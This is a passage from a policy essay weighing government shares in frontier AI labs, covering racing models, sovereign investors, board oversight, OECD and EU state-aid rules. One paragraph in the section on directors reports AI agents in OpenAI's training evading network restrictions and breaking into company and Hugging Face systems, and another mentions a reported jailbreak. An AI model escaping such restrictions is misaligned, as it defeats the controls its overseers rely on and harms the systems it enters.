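Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a closely related case in which three labs decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When the labs race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under what Gan calls a common rule, all three follow the single research share that maximises their combined value, and the period lasts 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.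 An owner who controlled all three labs would want the same rule, though Gan does not make that comparison.

The difference comes from what each decision-maker counts. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Someone deciding for all three labs would accept another month's delay if it lowered H by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving future profits a month later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. Its wish to reach the prize before the other labs adds another 0.075, so it requires a total reduction of 0.0825, about 33 times as large, before it agrees to wait.

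These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumed how fast the labs race and chose the strength of the contest to match. He took the starting figure of 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When he started from 25% instead, the common rule lowered the risk to about 4%. The model also leaves out foreign labs, which are the main concern of governments that want champions. A regulator could impose the common rule without owning shares.

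A stake in a single lab looks much weaker. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk stays at 57%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the paper's model, a government project that put safety first would encourage private rivals to be more careful too. That result depends on the government putting safety first, and people who fear a champion doubt that it would.

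*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) provides evidence from real companies on what happens when one venture capital firm owns shares in competing drug start-ups. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study followed 1,045 early drug trials at 481 American start-ups, 39% of which shared an investor with a close competitor. Shared investors held back the start-up that was behind. The venture firm NEA, for example, had invested in two companies testing obesity drugs, Rhythm Pharmaceuticals and Intarcia. After Rhythm moved ahead in 2012, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

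This partly supports the idea that a common owner reduces racing. The investors cut off the laggard and let the leader carry on, whereas a government worried about safety would most want to slow the leader. Fewer competitors would still lower the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. The effect was stronger for investors with larger stakes, which is another reason to expect little from a 5% stake.

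But the effect was stronger where there was already less competition. Taylor and colleagues say this suggests that some investors wanted market power for the surviving drug. A government that held back lagging AI labs could likewise leave customers with fewer choices and higher prices while its shares gained value. American Action Forum notes that Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The Sanders bill would put directors with identical goals on the boards of all the AI labs.

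AI companies already have many owners in common, and they still race. At least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI by September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also hold shares in both. Most of these investors are too small to control either company, so the continued race is only weak evidence that shared ownership doesn't restrain companies. Some investors also profit from the race. Nvidia sells more chips when the labs compete to train larger models, and those sales may matter more to it than the risk to its shares in the labs. A government that wanted economic growth or military superiority from AI might likewise care more about those goals than about the risk to its shares.

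### Which governments already own shares

Several governments have already bought into American developers, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has the broadest holdings. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that MGX helped lead funding rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026 and joined one at xAI. MGX also closed a $49 billion AI fund in July. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain from Anthropic's stock market listing at $20 billion. In October, OpenAI was in talks with MGX about more money, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026).

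Abu Dhabi had ambitions in AI before it bought shares in AI companies. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, years before MGX existed. MGX has invested in three rival labs, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. Abu Dhabi seems to hold the shares because it wants closer ties with the United States. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, noted that an Emirati delegation was seeking deeper links with American companies as Anthropic listed.

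The Qatar Investment Authority bought shares in Anthropic in three successive funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Zawya. Singapore's GIC invested in September and was a leader of the February round, according to GIC (2026). It then co-led the May round, in which Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, took part. Both Singaporean funds invest widely around the world, and nothing public suggests that these shares changed AI policy in Singapore or Qatar. Neither government decides whether Anthropic may release a model in the United States.

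Governments that own AI developers at home are closer to the case critics fear. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who heads the government, chairs both the fund and the company. Because the same person leads the government and the owner, nobody could say whether one influenced the other. The state created Humain to carry out a policy it had already chosen.

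In a 2017 plan, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. City governments, including Hangzhou's, have since invested in the model developer Zhipu. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, and took one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A stake that small brings in almost no money, and observers generally saw it as a way to supervise content. Beijing also requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities, whether or not the state owns shares in the developer.

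Kalash describes reports that India's government might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing power. There too, support for a domestic industry came before any government ownership.

The most informative case is in Europe. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was an early shareholder in the French developer Mistral. In November 2023 France opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act and asked for codes of conduct instead. Protecting its investment could explain France's position, but not why Germany and Italy took the same position with no known stake in Mistral. A wish for European champions explains the behaviour of all three governments, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to promote. The final law included binding rules anyway. Public funding has also lagged behind Europe's ambitions. Stanciuc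 reported that the EU had committed only about €1 billion of a €30 billion AI programme.

### Racing without shares

The United States raced China in AI without owning any part of its own leading labs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the Biden administration's two years of measures to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and then the April 2025 ban on exporting the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state which sees no limit to the harm of coming second will rationally remove safety measures to move faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology.

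If that describes how governments think, enmity between the United States and China is already close to 1, and owning shares can hardly raise it. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about a twentieth of annual US military spending. The claim that ownership causes governments to race is therefore weak for the two largest rivals, but more plausible for a country that has no security reason to race and could come to depend on one company's success.

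When a sale to a rival country would make money, a government concerned with security would block it, while one that wanted a return on its shares would be tempted to allow it. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again in return for 15% of the revenue. If the money influenced that decision, a financial interest made the government race less hard. Nvidia had also lobbied for the change, and the two countries were negotiating over trade, so the effect of the money is hard to isolate.

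Security and share ownership also give a government reasons to favour different labs. Security gives Washington a reason to help American labs against Chinese ones, but much less reason to obstruct a French or Canadian developer. It also gives Washington a reason to favour whichever American lab has the best model. A government protecting its shares would help its own lab against every competitor, including better American labs. If the United States took a stake in OpenAI alone and then moved military contracts to OpenAI while Anthropic or Google had stronger models at similar prices, security would be a poor explanation.

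## The case that ownership strengthens safety oversight

Sen. Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that voting shares and equal representation on every board would let the federal government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". When he introduced his bill, he said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, according to his office.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a gap in AI oversight. Companies build the models and decide when to use them, while independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop its development or use. Government ownership might fill this gap, because a government with enough directors on a company's board would have both inside information and the authority to act on it.

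Some defenders of public control go further than Sanders. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that start-ups should not be in charge of superintelligence and that a government-led project could use part of its lead over rivals to work on safety. Belfield expects a joint project between the United States, its allies and the companies to be safer and more legitimate than one run by large technology companies alone. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University have argued for "public AI", which the government would build and run. In all of these plans the government helps to run the work, so they offer little support for a 5% stake.

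A golden share limited to safety would be a much smaller step, since it would give the government only a veto over dangerous releases.

### What a director can find out

A director can ask a company's staff open questions, whereas a regulator has to know what to ask for. This difference matters most for dangers that arise before a company releases anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A government review of finished models would have come too late to catch these break-ins.

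A director might not have caught the unauthorised traffic either. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of it in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, and OpenAI's managers did not yet know about the problem.

Company law gives directors a reason to ask about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, whose Supreme Court in 2019 allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. A government director who demanded regular reports on dangerous behaviour by models would be doing an ordinary part of the job.

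Passing those reports to a safety agency is harder, because directors generally have to keep the company's information confidential. An investor who appoints a director often negotiates an agreement on what the director may share, and a government could do the same. The U.S. Senate text of the Sanders bill has no rule on such sharing. It requires a yearly public report on the positions the fund's directors have taken, but the report leaves out important information the company has not published, which would probably include a warning about an unreleased model.

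A shareholder with 5% of a company usually has no representative on its board. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some corporate records for a proper purpose, but the process is slow when a model is due for release next week. Outside evaluators may soon see more than directors or shareholders do. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving them permanent access equal to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same, without either company having to give up shares.

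### Stopping a release before anyone breaks a rule

A regulator normally needs a legal ground to stop a product, but a board can cancel a launch because its members are uneasy. This is probably the most valuable power that ownership offers for a technology whose dangers nobody can fully list in advance.

Shareholders do not have this power themselves, however. The board runs the company and usually leaves product launches to managers, so half the board seats may not be enough to stop a launch. If the company's rules require the board to approve each release, the fund's directors can block one with a tied vote. If managers can release a model on their own authority, the fund's directors need a majority to stop them. The Sanders bill does not require boards to approve releases.

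The bill might give the government more than half the board seats rather than the equal representation Sanders describes. In most American board elections, the candidates with the most votes win, and many shareholders never vote. A fund that voted its full 50% stake could therefore win every seat, and its managers would have to take as many as they could.

Under ordinary company law, a government director who blocked a profitable release purely for the public's benefit could be sued, though courts rarely overrule directors who acted in good faith and were well informed. The risk is smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. The bill's legal protection for the fund's directors would therefore matter more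 at Google or Meta.

A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation already has something close to a veto, because it can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to this with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The state obtained the commitment through its legal authority over nonprofits, without owning any of the company.

### Accepting lower profit

Private owners who delay a release lose the profit, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. A government answers to those other people and can accept a loss that private investors would refuse.

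But a government's willingness to do this doesn't depend on owning shares, since it would want to prevent a cyberattack either way. Shares give it votes, but they also make the delay more expensive for it. Under the Sanders plan, private investors would bear half of every loss the government chose to accept. They would pay less for new shares in a company whose directors could lawfully put other goals ahead of profit, so a developer that depends on raising money would have to grow more slowly, though Sanders might not object to that.

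Sharing the industry's gains could also make strict rules easier to defend. People who receive a payment from AI every year may be less likely to believe that regulators want to kill the industry. Some public-health researchers credit state liquor monopolies with reducing drinking, which suggests that a government can both profit from a product and restrict it. But the payment could also turn people against restrictions. If a safety hold lowered OpenAI's value by 10% for a year, the Sanders fund's payment to each American, roughly $1,000, would fall by about $6. If an industry-wide rule lowered the value of every company in the fund by 10%, the payment would fall by about $100. Few voters would notice losing $6, but a member of Congress could campaign against a rule that cost each of them $100.

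### When public ownership protects quality

The best theoretical support for public ownership comes from the economics of contracts. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service itself rather than pay a private contractor. Their answer depends on what a contract cannot specify. For example, a prison contract can set the number of meals a day, but not every situation in which a guard may use force.

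In the model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while effort i raises quality by β(i), net of its cost. The contract covers none of this, and the facility's owner decides on any change the contract does not mention.

A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep all of the savings, while the public bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission to cut costs or make improvements, and the government may replace the manager once it knows the idea. In the model, λ is the share of the gain, between 0 and 1, that cannot be had without the manager. Managers add effort until one more unit, which costs 1, brings them a return of 1. A prime marks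 the extra gain from that last unit.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

In the model, private owners cut costs too far because they ignore the damage this causes. Public managers take the damage into account, but they receive so little of any gain that they do too little to cut costs or make other improvements.

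A hypothetical example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose c(e) is 20√e, β(i) is 20√i, λ is one half, and each dollar saved lowers quality by a fixed amount.

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Net gain, private ownership | Net gain, public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 155 | 79 |
| 50 cents | 75 | 55 |
| 90 cents | −5 | 44 |

In this example, public ownership is better when each dollar saved reduces quality by more than about 63 cents. Doubling the potential gain from improving quality would raise that threshold to about 80 cents. If public managers in the original example were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the threshold would fall to about 33 cents.

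Hart and colleagues had limited evidence from prisons. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently. Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should run maximum-security prisons but buy weapons from private companies. Buyers can test whether a weapon performs as promised, and new designs are very valuable.

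Some features of frontier AI favour private ownership, and others favour government ownership. Customers can measure how well a model writes code, and competition to improve models has produced large gains, which favours private ownership. But no contract could have specified in advance how thoroughly OpenAI's engineers should investigate some odd network traffic in May. A company under pressure to launch can cut such investigations short without breaching any contract.

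The paper's discussion of armed forces comes closest to Sanders's argument. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, while a government that had hired a private army would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, by which time it might be too late to act.

In the model, these benefits come from the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A 5% shareholder in an AI company does not have that right. A golden share covering every model release would give the government some of it, so the theory supports a safety veto better than it supports a small stake. Hart and colleagues also note that any regulation can be read as an incomplete contract. Written safety rules therefore leave gaps too, but a regulator with broad discretion can decide what to do in those cases without owning any of the company.

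### What the government controlled without shares in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government showed that it could hold back frontier models without shareholder votes or a board seat. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

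Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company shut off both models for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

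The directive reportedly followed a warning from Amazon. RANE (2026) says Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it seems to have raised a safety concern at the risk of its own investment. But Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and builds competing models, so it had other ways to find the flaw and other reasons to report it.

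The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. Altman called it "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and said he was working to make the model generally available as fast as possible. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

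News that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake broke six days after the company delayed GPT-5.6. The government had influenced that release without the shares, so it did not need them for that purpose. The timing fits better with the suspicion that OpenAI wanted a friendlier regulator, although the company had first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025.

The government extended its influence again on 29 September, when Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could supply some of the inside information that supporters of ownership want from directors. Rosenbacke and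 colleagues would ask whether an auditor paid by the company is independent, and what the auditor can do when the company disagrees.

### Whether informal control lasts

Supporters of ownership can answer that a government that relies on requests to control companies could stop making them. The next president could revoke the June order in a day, the companies' promises are voluntary, and the export controls lasted 18 days. The government would still own its shares after a change of president if the law forbade selling them.

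Informal control is also open to abuse because it has no public standard. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the president asking him to publish it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back a model to help a rival company in which his family had invested. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and one comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that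 the June directive was part of that feud, though no public evidence settles whether it was.

These are good reasons to distrust control by request, but they do not show that owning shares would solve the problem. An administration willing to misuse export controls could also misuse shareholder votes and board appointments, and it would still have the export controls. The Sanders bill at least requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which is more than the public has been told about the review of models.

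A law on model releases would also be more durable than a request, and would not give the government shares to protect. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Belfield suggests letting regulators approve high-risk models on the basis of independent tests, and letting only companies that comply assemble large numbers of advanced chips. A Congress willing to take half of every large AI company could surely pass such a law. Ownership would still add something in areas the law did not cover, especially what companies do with models they have not released.

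### A commission for both safety and solvency

Much would depend on who casts the public's votes. The Sanders bill reserves one of the commission's seven seats for public safety or national security and another for someone who has managed a public fund or endowment. Others go to specialists in AI and privacy and to a representative of labour. The commission must consult the Secretary of Labor about managing the fund, but the bill does not require it to consult any agency that tests AI models.

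The commission's duties to promote public safety and "financial solvency" conflict less than they appear to, because solvency is a weaker demand than profit. A fund is solvent if it can pay what it owes. This fund would have no large fixed debts, and its yearly payout would shrink automatically with the value of its shares. The commission could therefore accept a large fall in share prices and still keep the fund solvent. The two duties would conflict if a safety hold threatened to bankrupt a developer and the commission read "solvency" to cover the companies as well as the fund.

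The bill does not specify what the commission should do then. It shields a director from lawsuits for delaying a model to protect public safety, but it also shields one who votes to release a dangerous model to keep the company solvent. Only the commission could discipline the second director, by choosing someone else.

The commission would be housed in the Treasury Department, and the June order also made the Treasury Secretary one of the officials in charge of designing the review of new models. The Supreme Court has narrowed protections against removal in recent years, so it may strike down the bill's limits on removing commissioners. If it did, a president who wanted a model released could dismiss the commissioners holding it back.

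## The case that separating the state's roles resolves the conflict

The fourth position is that the danger comes from giving one official or agency several roles, not from ownership itself. On this view, a government can own shares in an AI developer and still review the developer's models strictly, as long as the people who manage the shares have no power over the reviewers and the reviewers get neither credit nor blame for the share price.

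### The OECD's rules for state owners

Since 2005, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has issued guidelines for governments that have state-owned enterprises, which are companies that a government owns or controls. The current edition is the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024).

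The OECD warns that a state becomes "a major market player and an arbitrator" when it makes the rules for a market and also owns a company in it. It recommends giving the state's role as owner to a body that neither regulates the industry nor makes policy for it. That body should also be separate from the company's main government customers and suppliers. In the United States, this would rule out the Commerce Department as a holder of AI shares, because it reviews AI models, and the Defense Department, because it buys them. The Sanders commission would not qualify either, because it would be housed in the Treasury, which helps design the reviews.

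The OECD wants the ownership body to publish its reasons for owning each company, its goals for the company, and how it will handle conflicts between those goals. The Sanders bill would not meet the last requirement because it lists five goals without ranking them. The OECD also wants governments to change a company's goals only openly and only when its mission changes fundamentally, and otherwise to let the board and managers run the company. It would then be improper for a minister to ask the chief executive to launch a model before an election.

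Politicians who can materially affect a company's operating conditions should stay off its board. Civil servants may serve unless they also take part in regulatory decisions about the company. The company should disclose any guarantees or other financial help it gets from the state. The state should apply the same laws to the company as to its private competitors, and enforce them equally.

The guidelines would also make it harder for government directors to pass warnings to a safety agency. The OECD tells ownership bodies to keep board discussions confidential, and says a shareholding state should get no more information than its shares entitle it to. The agency would therefore need its own legal power to demand test results.

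The OECD guidelines apply only where the state controls the company, so they don't cover a 5% stake without special rights. They would probably cover the Sanders fund, because it could elect a majority of directors. The OECD therefore has the least advice for the American deals most likely to happen, though a government could still choose to separate the roles in those deals.

### Competitive neutrality

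Equal treatment under law is part of competitive neutrality, the broader principle that a company's ownership should not give it an advantage or disadvantage. OECD governments adopted a recommendation on competitive neutrality in May 2021. According to the OECD's *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit*, the principle covers competition law, regulation, government purchasing, state support and payment for public services. A government would breach it by buying AI services only from its own lab, or by exempting that lab from a rule that rival labs had to follow.

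Neutrality, however, only requires a government to treat companies equally, whether strictly or leniently. A government that owned 5% of every leading American developer and relaxed its safety reviews for all of them would still be neutral between them. The principle therefore offers little protection under the plan OpenAI has proposed.

### What a private investor would have done

European Union law makes part of this principle binding. Article 107(1) of the EU's founding treaty generally prohibits state aid. EUR-Lex's *Notion of State aid* defines this as support that comes from the state or its resources, gives selected companies an advantage, distorts or could distort competition, and affects trade between EU countries. A government normally has to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before granting aid. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order the company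 to return unlawful aid with interest.

EU law allows state ownership. Governments may buy shares, lend money and sell property if the terms are ones a private company would have accepted. The Commission explains how it checks this in a 2016 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union. For an investment, it asks whether a private investor of similar size could have made the same investment in similar circumstances.

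In principle, the test separates the state's roles. The Commission counts only what the state stands to gain or lose as an investor, and ignores jobs, regional development and other reasons that only a public authority would have. The EU's Court of Justice applied this distinction in 2012, according to JD Supra's summary, in a case where France had given up a tax claim on its electricity company, EDF. The court held that the Commission had to examine whether France had acted as a shareholder, even though it had used a tax measure.

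The government also has to show what it knew when it decided, usually with a business plan, and cannot rely on a later profit. If the Intel stake had been a European deal, the later rise in the share price would not have shown that it passed the test.

A government can pass the test most easily by investing alongside private investors, at the same time and on the same terms, with enough private money involved for those investors' judgement to count as evidence. The Commission accepted a private share of one-third in a broadband company in Amsterdam but rejected one of 10% in the Agricultural Bank of Greece. Otherwise a government can hold an open tender, compare its terms with similar private deals, or use a standard valuation method.

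### Cheap computing power for a state-owned lab

The EU already offers a realistic setting for the test. EU governments adopted a regulation in June 2024 that gives private users, including start-ups, access to public supercomputers for AI, according to the Council of the EU. The EU and 18 member states have since agreed to jointly buy computing time from a new set of much larger AI data centres, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports. Somebody will have to decide which developers get that time and what they pay.

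Suppose a European government owns 60% of an AI lab and private investors own the rest. A public supercomputing centre sells the lab 40 million processor-hours for €1 each, while rival labs pay the market price of €2.50, so the lab saves €60 million.

The four elements of state aid look easy to establish. The state gives up revenue, only this lab benefits, the discount helps it against its rivals, and AI companies sell across borders. If the lab had paid the market price, there would be no aid, even if the state had subsidised the supercomputer's construction, as the European Commission made clear when it published the notice.

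The government could reply that it is an owner investing in its own company. Under its business plan, the deal has a 30% chance of raising the lab's value by €250 million in today's money, after the lab has paid for the computing, and otherwise has no effect. The expected gain is €75 million, but the government owns only 60% of the lab, so its share is €45 million, less than the €60 million it is giving up. A private investor in that position would refuse, or would demand new shares in return for the discount. The deal therefore fails the test, and the lab may have to repay €60 million plus interest.

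A government that owned the whole lab could expect the full €75 million and might pass, but one that owned 5% could expect only €3.75 million. Small stakes therefore make this kind of favour very hard to defend as an investment. Even if the lab's value then rose by €250 million, the deal would still fail, because the Commission judges it on what the government knew beforehand.

The test does not count reasons the government might add, such as that Europe needs a lab of its own or that the lab will use the computers for safety research. The Commission can approve some aid that serves a public purpose, but that is a separate decision.

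Suppose instead that the government's safety reviewers finish reviewing the lab's model in two weeks but take two months to review a rival's. The lab might gain more from this than from cheap computing, yet it would probably not be state aid, because it uses no public money. In PreussenElektra (2001), the Court of Justice held that a German rule forcing companies to buy renewable electricity was not aid to its producers, even though the rule was likely to reduce tax revenue. A waived fine might be different, since under the Commission's notice failing to collect debts can be aid. The strongest legal regime for separating owner from regulator therefore does little to prevent a lenient safety review, which is what critics of AI stakes fear most.

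### Rules without much force

The OECD texts cover more of the problem than EU law does, but nobody can enforce them. Governments that sign up agree only to take "due account" of the guidelines, and a company that loses business to a favoured state-owned rival cannot sue over a breach.

Both sets of rules also grew out of worries about unfair competition, waste and corruption. The OECD expects boards to manage risk, and its call for separation covers any industry regulator, which would include a safety agency. But it says much more about cheap loans and procurement than about how an inspector should stop a dangerous product made by a state-owned company.

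The rules also depend on regulators who can resist ministers. The OECD acknowledges that enforcement against state-controlled companies causes friction inside government. Moving the shares from one department to another does not help much if the same president can dismiss the heads of both. Separating the fund from the safety agency also does not give the agency the protections it needs, such as fixed terms for its leaders, a secure budget and a legal duty to publish the reasons for its decisions.

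### How far governments comply

Governments often fail at even the easier parts of separating their roles. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* compares practices across nearly 59 jurisdictions, though the sample varies by question.

| Practice | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Has an overall policy on state ownership | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| Has one central body that does nothing but exercise ownership | 6 of 55 (11%) |
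| Regulates state-owned companies in a similar or equal way to private ones | 43 of 54 (80%) |
| Has mechanisms to prevent preferential credit | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Requires all state-owned companies to disclose who controls them and how | 17 of 44 (39%) |

The six countries with a single dedicated owner are Israel, Italy, Korea, Peru, Slovenia and Sweden. Another 23 have a weaker arrangement, such as a central body for part of the portfolio or a coordinating department. In 15, including the United States, Germany and Japan, many ministries own companies separately. That group's share rose from 17% in 2021 to 27%, partly because the OECD added new countries to the survey. The figure for preferential credit may be too low, since a blank in the data means a government did not answer.

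The 80% figure for equal regulation is encouraging, but it mostly reflects formal rules. Competition law applies to commercial state-owned companies in nearly every country, yet the OECD cites studies suggesting that authorities may treat them more leniently in merger reviews and antitrust cases. It also reports that governments gave more help to industrial companies in which they held a stake of 25% or more. Adjusted for company size, that help was two to three times higher than what rivals with smaller state holdings, or none, got. Some of those governments, however, may have bought shares in companies they already favoured.

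The Philippines shows that the gap between law and enforcement can be wide. A 2011 law requires a "clear separation" of the government's roles, and the competition authority can investigate state-owned companies. An OECD review reported by BusinessWorld found that the authority had not taken enforcement action against any of them. The companies may have done nothing wrong, but the review also found that public purchasing tended to favour them.

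### A passive fund for AI shares

Kalash adapts the separation of state roles to small stakes in AI companies. A ring-fenced fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI could run it. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended. It would either take no board seats or fill them with independent directors who have a narrow financial mandate. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust law, liability or safety rules, and would have to compete for government contracts in open tenders.

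The OECD wants the state to be an active owner that uses its votes, because managers may put their own interests first if the owner is passive. Kalash accepts the risk of passive ownership to keep politicians away from the models. At a company like Anthropic, where many large private shareholders can watch the managers, a passive state shareholder would probably do little harm.

The plan would also give up the power that Sanders wants most. Kalash would have legislators set safety rules in general laws, and independent regulators and courts enforce them without pressure from shareholders. That works only if such laws exist. American review of new models is voluntary, so a promise not to protect a company from safety regulation would currently have very little effect on it. Kalash's firewall keeps the fund's managers out of safety decisions, but a president who wanted to boast about the fund's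 returns could still pressure the reviewers.

### The facts in dispute

The four positions rest partly on claims about how governments behave, and older industries can test them.

Some critics expect regulation to be soft, which would mean that regulators go easier on companies their own government owns than on comparable private ones. Inspection and penalty records from public and private utilities provide direct evidence on whether they do. Critics who fear a national champion also need evidence that governments shield the companies they own from rivals and scandals, and part-owned carmakers are a good place to look for it.

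The case for separating the roles also depends on whether money alone, without control of the company, is enough to make a regulator lenient. One test is how governments regulate a harmful product when they own no shares in its sellers but depend on taxing them. If these governments regulate gently, a passive stake is risky, and so is the tax that many critics prefer. If they don't, Kalash's fund looks much safer.

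Sanders's argument depends on public owners running companies at least as safely as private owners do. Accident rates are the relevant evidence, and they could support the opposite conclusion from inspection records. Even if inspectors fined a state-owned mine less often than a private one, fewer of its miners might die if its managers were under less pressure to cut costs.

Whether separation works is the hardest of these questions to settle. Several countries have split the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation, and Norway divided the state's roles in its oil industry. Singapore's Temasek and similar holding companies stand between ministers and the businesses they own. Judging these arrangements requires knowing whether officials then made different decisions, which a new organisation chart cannot show. Countries that separate the roles well may also have had honest courts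 and a strong civil service to begin with, which could explain a good record just as easily.

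## Whether regulators go easier on facilities their government owns

In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked in *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs) whether one government agency could change another's behaviour. They were pessimistic, and suggested that a government that wants to regulate widely may have to leave most businesses in private hands.

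Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sets out the obstacles they saw. The federal government can threaten to withhold Medicare money from a private hospital, but not from a veterans' hospital that Congress funds directly. Public bodies also have goals that compete with the rules. For example, the Boston Housing Authority broke housing codes and pointed to its duty to keep rents low. A regulator doesn't control another agency's budget or staff, and that agency can look for allies elsewhere in government.

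One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the federal government owns. TVA funds itself through electricity sales and bonds, and its mission is to supply cheap power. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped its Tellico Dam because the project threatened an endangered fish. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the next year.

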